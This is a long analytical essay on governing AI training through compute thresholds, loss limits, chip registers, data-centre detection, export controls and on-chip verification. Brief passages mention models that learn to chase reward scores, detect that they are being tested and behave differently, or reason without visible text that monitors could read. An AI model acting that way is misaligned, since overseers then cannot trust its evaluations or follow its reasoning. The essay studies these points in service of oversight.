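Raising a threshold makes sense only if dangerous models keep getting bigger. Kaplan disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models had stayed below 10^26 FLOP, which counts against that assumption. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added the same day that many had used considerably less. McCandlish later clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

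Outsiders cannot tell from the disclosure which models fell below 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that "most" is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Even so, a law with a threshold of 10^26 misses models that it was meant to catch. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety report when it releases a model above the threshold, and a capable Claude model that needed less compute would not trigger that requirement. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Total computing power would still matter, because the developer would need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

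Anthropic supported SB 53 but called its training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

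David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, opposes the lower figure. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, he wrote that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He repeated the objection on 30 November, arguing that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) adds that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened that comparison, since some frontier models were evidently much closer to 10^25.

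Sacks's point about cost holds despite the disclosure. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Legislators could exempt such companies with a revenue test. SB 53 already applies its heavier duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But the exemption would also cover a start-up that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

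### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Training a dangerous model takes less computation as methods improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the speed of this algorithmic progress. Individual tests are a poor guide because models reach full marks within months or years, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that places AI models and tests on a single scale, even when two models have never taken the same test. Using this scale, they estimated that the computation needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold each year.

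If a capability takes C₀ operations today, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / 6^t.

| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |

At this rate, the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold in about 15 months, so lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets only that much progress. The Biden order set its threshold at 10^26 in October 2023. At the same rate, a developer in October 2026 could match a 10^26 model from October 2023 with about 130 chips.

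Older projections had training costs falling more slowly. CNAS, an American security think tank, expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware together to cut the cost of training a model of given capability about fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in five years. A sixfold cut each year from better algorithms alone would come to nearly 8,000-fold over the same period.

The three-year figure is probably too pessimistic about small training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help large runs more than small ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A developer with 130 chips would gain less from such methods than the average suggests, and would also have to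 know them, while frontier companies keep their best methods secret.

But progress may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Improvement in the models' capability scores did not accelerate as much, so it is unclear how much of the acceleration in loss would show up in an updated version of the sixfold figure.

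A ban meant to keep a certain capability out of reach would therefore need a limit that falls every year, perhaps by a factor of six. At that rate, a limit of 10^24 would fall below 5 × 10^21 after three years, which is less than Meta used in some of its experiments before it trained Llama.

### Computation that a pretraining count leaves out

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the computation used in pretraining. In early 2024, later training usually took about 1 percent as much computation, and developers repeated it many times on the same model, so measuring it seemed not worth the effort. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining could help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation.

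In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that o1 outperformed other frontier models in mathematics and coding, and that a much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many of them. Training o1-mini almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that training after the first stage used 10 to 20 percent of total training compute, and they expected that share to grow.

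Legislators can include this computation by defining "training" more widely. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a recital to the EU AI Act also counts generating artificial training data. A wider definition raises further questions, several of which Ball and Ramakrishnan list. Officials must decide whether repeated work counts twice when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and whether a failed experiment on the model counts at all. A model that keeps learning from its users after release never finishes training. If a company uses a regulated model to invent a more efficient design, the next model may fall below the threshold because of the regulated model's work. Officials can answer these questions, but different states may answer them differently, and a company near the threshold will look for the most favourable reading.

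*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines related ways to get a better model with less computation counted toward the threshold, such as building on an existing model instead of training a new one. It still defends the thresholds as an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous models before anyone has tested them.

No definition of training includes the computation that a finished model performs when someone uses it. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces, according to the formula for a single pass through a model. Letting it reason for ten million tokens on one problem takes about 2 × 10^18 operations, a fifty-millionth of a 10^26 training run. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that AI agents solved harder tasks when researchers raised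 the limits that tests normally place on their computation. A user can therefore make a model more capable long after its developer has reported the size of the training run.

### Rules for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. A law would apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or on compute. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier, which is few enough for a regulator to know each one well. The law could also cover activities that aren't tied to a single model, such as protecting secret algorithms or watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems. If progress moved from pretraining to another method, the law would still cover the same companies.

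California's SB 53 combines a compute threshold for models with a revenue threshold for developers' heavier duties. The state has yet to settle some details. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, lists which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape for years how the state manages AI risks.

A spending threshold also covers less over time, because a company can reproduce last year's frontier model for a fraction of the original cost. Spending is also hard to measure. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million in 2024, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments. A regulator that accepted it would have exempted DeepSeek, but might not have done so after counting the company's spending on chips and staff. Large companies would have to separate spending on AI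 research from the rest of their engineering budgets, and smaller ones could divide the work among partners to stay under the threshold.

A company threshold suits reporting, inspection and licensing, where the regulator deals with the whole organisation. It does not identify which work a company must stop, so a cap or pause on training still needs some way to tell forbidden runs from permitted ones.

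### Tests of capability

Regulators could test what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or guide someone through making a pathogen. These tests measure danger much more directly than a count of training operations does, and better algorithms do not make them obsolete.

Regulators cannot use a capability threshold to decide whether a training run may begin, because the model does not exist yet and cannot be tested. A developer could pause partway through training to test the model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that abilities are hardest to assess during training. They add that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them.

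AISI's experiments suggest that a model may also pass as harmless when testers use little computing power and fail when they use more, so a legal standard would have to specify the amount. Some models can detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently.

### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers instead compare their models by pretraining loss or its equivalent, perplexity. A model's loss on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average over many tokens is the model's loss, which is also the logarithm of its perplexity. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on a sample of the company's own code, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 47 percent for the right token.

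Pachocki suggests "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November. OpenAI would enter that range in two and a half to four months at the rate that Cotra and colleagues measured for 2026, or in one and a half to two and a half years at the rate of earlier years.

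A loss limit solves the main problem with a compute threshold, which is that the threshold becomes looser as algorithms improve. A more efficient method lowers the loss and so brings the developer closer to the limit. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and loss can still show improvement after a model gets full marks on a test.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. The most concrete is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. He compares OpenAI's models using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of the kind Ho and colleagues developed, and 机器之心 gives the figures.

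| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule barring models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was far more capable. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period.

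Kaplan also objects that a developer can easily make its loss look worse than it is. It might change how training winds down, or train the model partly for some goal other than predicting the next token. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so worsening the figure does the developer almost no commercial harm, whereas a company that lowered its capability score would have to sell a worse product or lie. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss becomes infinite the first time a Z appears, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues worry more about subtle changes to the training method, where it may be unclear whether a company is cheating at all.

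Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. He cites four Claude models that went through later training together. Their misbehaviour scores in automated audits fell with size, from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. This evidence is thin, because all four models come from one company and Kaplan acknowledges that the largest was also the most likely to recognise a test. On the other side, OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves human monitors less to read.

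Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models each have a total loss of 100 on a passage, they predicted it equally well, but a model that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss per token of 1.0 and a model that splits it into 130 has 0.77. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this effect. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily assemble a shared text for everyone to use.

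Larsen and colleagues are more concerned that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in place. If a company then broke the limit, or everyone agreed to lift it, models could improve very quickly. They still favour the proposal because it would buy some time and could start a standard that others improve. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

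All of those measurements require running the model, so they need the developer's cooperation. An inspector dealing with a secretive company or a foreign government may have access only to the hardware. Compute is therefore likely to remain part of any rule that outsiders must verify, even though it has become a poorer guide to what a model can do.

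## Tracking AI chips and finding data centres

According to Koonin, an inspector of AI development would have "no physical signature to detect, no material to interdict, no facility to inspect". He ranks dangerous technologies by how much evidence they leave. A nuclear weapons programme needs large plants that satellites can photograph, and its tests register on seismometers and release particles into the air. A biological weapons programme leaves less evidence, but suppliers can flag orders for dangerous DNA, and a government that planned to release a germ might first vaccinate its own people. Koonin puts AI last because he thinks an outsider could not recognise even the training of a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers. Anyone who obtains the finished model can copy it in seconds.

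The strength of this argument depends on the size of the training run. If Koonin's model read 15.6 trillion tokens, as Llama 3.1-405B did, its training would take about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1,900 H100s for 100 days. Those chips would draw about 2 MW, which is not unusual for a large hospital. A run of 10^27 FLOP, close to the largest today, would take 290,000 H100s and at least 290 MW, as much as a small power station produces. The chips are also a material that governments can count, because very few companies can make them.

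### How a chip reaches a data centre

Nvidia designs the H100 and its successors but does not manufacture them. Manufacturing depends on lithography, in which a machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. TSMC, in Taiwan, buys these machines and makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors.

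An AI chip also needs memory that can deliver data about as fast as the processor uses it. This high-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips, and only three companies produce it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A factory then packages the AI chip by mounting the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a thin base that connects them. TSMC dominates this step too, and no other company can package AI chips on a comparable scale with as few defects. Server makers such as Supermicro then build the chips into servers, often eight to a server, and sell them to data centre owners.

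Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that these bottlenecks would let governments monitor chip production. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, and examined only whether monitoring is technically possible, leaving aside law, commerce and national sovereignty. The main exception to the bottlenecks is China, where factories make AI chips for Huawei with older lithography machines. Inspectors at TSMC would not see those chips, so a worldwide register would need China's agreement.

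### Registering each chip

A register could track a chip through each of these steps. TSMC would record every processor that passed its tests, using the unique number that Balwit says is hard to remove. The packaging plant would record the finished chip, the server maker would record which server it went into, and the data centre would confirm its arrival. After that, the owner would report any sale, move or disposal.

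Inspectors could then check each site's records, as the IAEA does for plutonium. Their job would be easier in one respect, because chips can be counted exactly and measurement error cannot explain missing ones. Memory makers could provide a second count, because each type of AI chip uses a fixed number of memory stacks. If a factory had bought memory for 100,000 chips but registered only 90,000, inspectors could ask about the other 10,000.

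Koopmanschap and Barten would also require every new AI chip to go to a monitored data centre. Officials would normally refuse requests to send chips elsewhere or to export chip-making machines to countries outside the agreement. Any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. If tracking failed, governments could halt all production of new chips, because only a handful of plants and suppliers would have to stop.

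A secret factory could defeat this system, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build one for frontier AI chips today or in the next few years, because such plants are too large and complex. As the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls, simpler factories might be enough. Even then, they argue, a secret factory would be larger and easier to find than a data centre using its chips. Their analysis does not cover consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors, which many more people own and can also use to train models, though less efficiently.

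A register also needs a minimum size, below which owners don't have to report their chips. MIRI's draft treaty would set it at the equivalent of 16 H100s, about one rack. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit in operations per second. It is equivalent to roughly 100 H100s in *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues, and roughly 1,000 in Aguirre's proposal.

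### Finding the chips that already exist

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors must stop monitored data centres from breaking the rules, which means checking what their chips do. They must also make sure that new chips go only to monitored data centres, and find chips that are already elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight earlier proposals for international agreements or ways of verifying them, and found that most of the attention had gone to monitored data centres. As training a dangerous model takes less computing power, they expect finding hidden chips to be the first of the three tasks to become impractical.

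Public records are more useful for identifying who owns AI chips than for locating them. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. (The unit appears to be H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips differs.) Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

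That million is no larger than a recent error in the data. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the group found it had not subtracted the cloud company Oracle's chips from its "other" category. The mistake had inflated both that category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. Anyone using such figures to look for hidden chips would need better records, such as the manufacturers' own sales data.

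Epoch AI has located data centres that house about 15 percent of the world's AI chips, or roughly 3 million chips. It looked only for the largest sites, using permits, company documents and satellite images, so a government with legal powers could certainly find more. But even a small fraction left unfound would matter, because a million H100-equivalents could complete 34 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP each in 100 days.

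If the register covered every new chip, governments would have to search for old ones only once, when the agreement began. Older chips would also make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, today's chips will account for about a sixth of the total in two years. However, their share would fall more slowly if the treaty also limited production, and old chips can do more as algorithms improve.

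### What a satellite can see

A large data centre is recognisable from above mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, even though its chips could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers stands out. A site with a tenth of that computing power has cooling equipment that looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's.

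The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's figures with the speed Meta got from its H100s. The counts cover data centres of every kind and come from a 2023 study.

| H100-equivalents | Power | FLOP in 100 days | Cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.5 × 10^25 | Cooling towers or large chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.5 × 10^24 | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
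| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.5 × 10^23 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A satellite search could therefore help enforce Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP, and probably a cap of 10^26. It would be much less useful for the European Union's threshold of 10^25 or MIRI's proposed ban above 10^24, because 100-day runs of those sizes need far fewer than 10,000 H100s. All three registration proposals include clusters far too small for a satellite to pick out, so those rules would rely on owners to register and on sales records to identify those who hadn't.

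The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from one image classifier, a program that sorts pictures, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Its true limit could therefore lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW, and a better program might have a different limit. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study shows only that detection is possible at 10 MW, and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. In a search of a whole country, even a small rate of mistaking ordinary buildings for data centres would produce a long list of warehouses and hospitals for someone to check.

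A 10 MW data centre can also hold more computing power each year, because newer chips perform more operations with the same electricity. A rule written in megawatts would therefore become looser unless regulators updated it.

Electricity records could narrow down the list of possible data centres. Most offices use less power at night, while data centres run at a nearly constant load. But smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night, and the United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A utility could easily notice a new 10 MW customer without learning that it was training AI. Inspectors would need the utility's cooperation to see the records and permission to fly aircraft over a site, though they can take satellite pictures of another country without permission.

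### Data centres that someone hides

These estimates assume the owner has not tried to hide anything. If the owner has, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or even 100,000, though they think the larger one would be difficult to hide. They say researchers have barely studied how well concealment would work. The million or so chips that public records might leave unexplained give only a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

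A government that built a secret data centre would have to disguise the building and keep quiet the engineers, builders and suppliers, who would all know something about it. Many proposals therefore include protection and rewards for whistleblowers. Relying on whistleblowers works less well for smaller sites, because fewer people work at them. Comparing purchases with plausible uses may help more, as it did when inspectors examined how much bacterial nutrient Iraq had bought. A company that has bought 50,000 chips, for example, should be able to show an inspector where they are.

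### What export controls have shown

The best real evidence on chip enforcement comes from the United States, which has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls and tightened them in October 2023. Smugglers have since moved chips into China on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 had the computing power of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but a third of China's.

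Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and press reports said had gone missing or left legitimate supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for roughly 90 percent of that total. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling comes to light, with a central guess of 25 percent. This raised the figure to about 530,000.

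Their other method multiplied the number of dealers in the Chinese market by the amount each probably sold, which gave about 700,000. It drew on earlier work by CNAS (2025), which found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The two results are fairly close, but neither method directly measures how much smuggling goes undetected, so their agreement only modestly supports the total.

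Trade statistics also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs officers keep these records for other purposes, and anyone can compare them without entering a data centre.

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people in the Supermicro case with conspiring to divert servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to an intermediary company that sent most of them on to China. The indictment includes their explicit allegation that $510 million worth of servers reached China, all from shipments in April and May 2025. Courts have not yet tested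 most of the allegations included in Epoch AI's total.

In the Megaspeed case, suspicion arose from comparing the company's purchases with its stock. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed says it takes its export obligations seriously and has hired a law firm to count its processors. In December 2026, prosecutors charged three technology executives over a smuggling scheme involving the company, according to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026).

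Between President Trump's return to office and mid-November 2026, American prosecutors charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. So investigators can trace chips, but often only after large numbers have gone missing. Smugglers have also deceived inspectors who announced their visits in advance, according to reports relayed in Allen's *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee in 2025.

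Export controls on AI chips have been hard to enforce because no register followed each chip after its sale, and Chinese law does not forbid trading in chips that the United States restricts. Koonin cites the evasion of these controls as a reason to expect AI agreements to fail, but if China joined an agreement, its police could go after the dealers who now advertise openly. If its government only pretended to cooperate, enforcement would remain about as difficult as it is today, and the stakes would be higher.

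The United States has also changed its export limits repeatedly. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under the earlier rules, and then lifted the restriction in July. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China and began judging each application separately (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Some of the rise in smuggling during 2025 followed from that year's changes, since banning a popular chip creates a market for smuggled ones.

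### Renting chips in another country

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to a site outside China, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But Chinese companies could generally still rent computing power from foreign data centres. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate does not include this use, because the chips never enter China.

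BIS restricted the practice on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that data centres already providing such services have 90 days to get a licence or may face restrictions on future chip purchases.

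The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

and 12 million units correspond to about 760 H100s. They would draw less than 1 MW and could complete a run of about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. No satellite could reliably find a cluster of that size, let alone reveal who was renting it. Enforcement therefore depends on data centre operators identifying their customers and the customers' parent companies, much as banks do.

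The same rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. Data centres whose parent company is headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipment. The rule also formally repeals most of a January 2025 framework that would have set up worldwide chip licensing. After protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that framework.

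### Chips that report their location

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism for exported AI chips that lets officials verify whether someone has diverted them. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department several options, including periodic audits at the buyer's site and electronic location checks.

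An electronic check relies on the speed of light. An official sends a signal to the chip from a computer at a known location and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal can outrun light, a reply after t seconds means that the chip is at most

d = ct / 2

away, where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. If the computer were in Kuala Lumpur, the chip could not be in mainland China. Internet signals travel more slowly than light in a vacuum and rarely take a direct route, so the chip would usually be closer than this limit suggests. The check can show which country a chip is in more easily than which building.

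The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman and cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to journalists' questions about it. Foster's account is only second-hand evidence, but he discussed the engineering with the manufacturer.

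Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. Owners who know when an inspector is coming can prepare, as Allen's testimony also suggests. The department could fix this in its regulations. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long given how fast AI is developing.

In December 2026, the House's text of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chips and chip-making machines, and Congress was on track to pass it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). One of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

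The tracking requirement would apply to chips that go to or move within foreign countries. It would not give regulators a list of chips in American data centres, which a general limit on training would need. But once Nvidia had built a location check into chips for export, the hardest engineering would be done, and Congress could extend the requirement to domestic chips.

### Training across several sites

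Developers usually train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connections within a building are much faster than those between cities. Over the past few years, researchers have developed methods that let groups of chips work separately for longer and send one another less data when they combine their results. The main legitimate reason to split training between sites is to draw on several power grids when no single one can supply enough electricity.

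*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises two Epoch AI studies of training a single model across separate data centres. In the first, Sevilla and Troynikov (2025) concluded that developers could link very large data centres for one run. Their example joins 23 sites with 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable and uses 10 GW of electricity. Each site would draw more than 400 MW on average, over 40 times the smallest draw that Clymer's classifier could reliably detect, so splitting a run this way would not hide it. The second study collected examples of models that developers had already trained across separate sites and used them to forecast how large such runs could become.

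Smaller sites are a greater concern for regulators. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, finds that distributed training could undermine rules that depend on registering large clusters. Rahman recommends registering clusters by memory as well as computing power, backed by chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections.

A register of individual chips would remain useful because distributed training still needs hardware, and usually more of it, since training loses some efficiency when the chips are far apart. Regulators can also count connected sites together. BIS's remote-access rule already adds up the computing power of data centres that operate as a single system, even when they are in different places.

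## Checking what the chips are used for

A complete register could show that a company keeps 29,000 H100s at a certain address, but not whether it is using them to train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. All three uses consist mostly of the same basic arithmetic. Inspectors could find out by reading the code on the machines, which would take little new technology, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. But a company's code and model weights (another name for parameters) are its most valuable secrets, and a government might guard them as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. Researchers on verification, which means checking that companies or states keep to a rule, have therefore looked for methods that reveal whether a training run was forbidden and almost nothing else.

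### Snapshots, records and re-runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a 2022 language model, describes in detail a system for checking what chips are used for. The system is meant to detect a forbidden training run within about a month of its end, even if the developer is a government willing to tamper with its own chips.

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide its weights among many chips, and each chip's share changes during training. Under this system, each chip's built-in software would pause it at random moments, on average once every ten days in Shavit's example, and copy its share of the weights. The owner would keep the copy, and the chip would store only a hash of it for the inspector. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the copy. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights, but anyone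 who later receives the copy can compute the hash again and see whether it matches. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

The developer keeps a record of each training run, which Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the settings, the training data in the order they were used, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. For every snapshot that inspectors find, the developer must produce the transcript of the run it came from. This applies even to small runs, because inspectors cannot tell from one chip's share of the weights how large the whole run was.

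Inspectors choose chips at random and either examine them on site or have the owner send them to a neutral location. They compare each serial number with the register, read the stored hashes and look for tampering. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited time alone with a chip can defeat its security features, but expects most such attacks to leave visible damage.

Finally, the inspectors check that the transcript is true. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so they choose a few checkpoints and repeat only the training that followed each one. Suppose the transcript gives weights W₁ at one checkpoint and W₂ at the next. The inspectors train from W₁ on the recorded data, obtain weights W₂′, and accept that part of the record if

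‖W₂ − W₂′‖ < ε.

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is a small allowance for the random differences that arise when chips repeat a calculation. Once they trust the transcript, they can use it to work out how much computation the run took or what data it used, and they can test the finished model.

All of this would happen in a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have checked and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer would bring the transcript there, and the inspectors would learn only whether it matched the hashes and whether the run broke the rule.

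### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a fraction f of an owner's chips took part in a forbidden run. Each random inspection then has a chance of 1 − f of missing it, and n inspections all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one participating chip is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1 percent of the chips were used in a large training run, inspecting 300 chips at random would find at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. This probability depends on the fraction of chips used in the run and hardly at all on the total number, so 300 inspections work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000.

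The table applies the formula to 100-day runs, first for a company with 100,000 H100s and then for the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents.

| Size of run | H100s taking part | Inspections for a 95% chance, one company | Inspections for a 95% chance, whole world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 1,030 | 155,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 102 | 15,500 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 9 | 1,550 |
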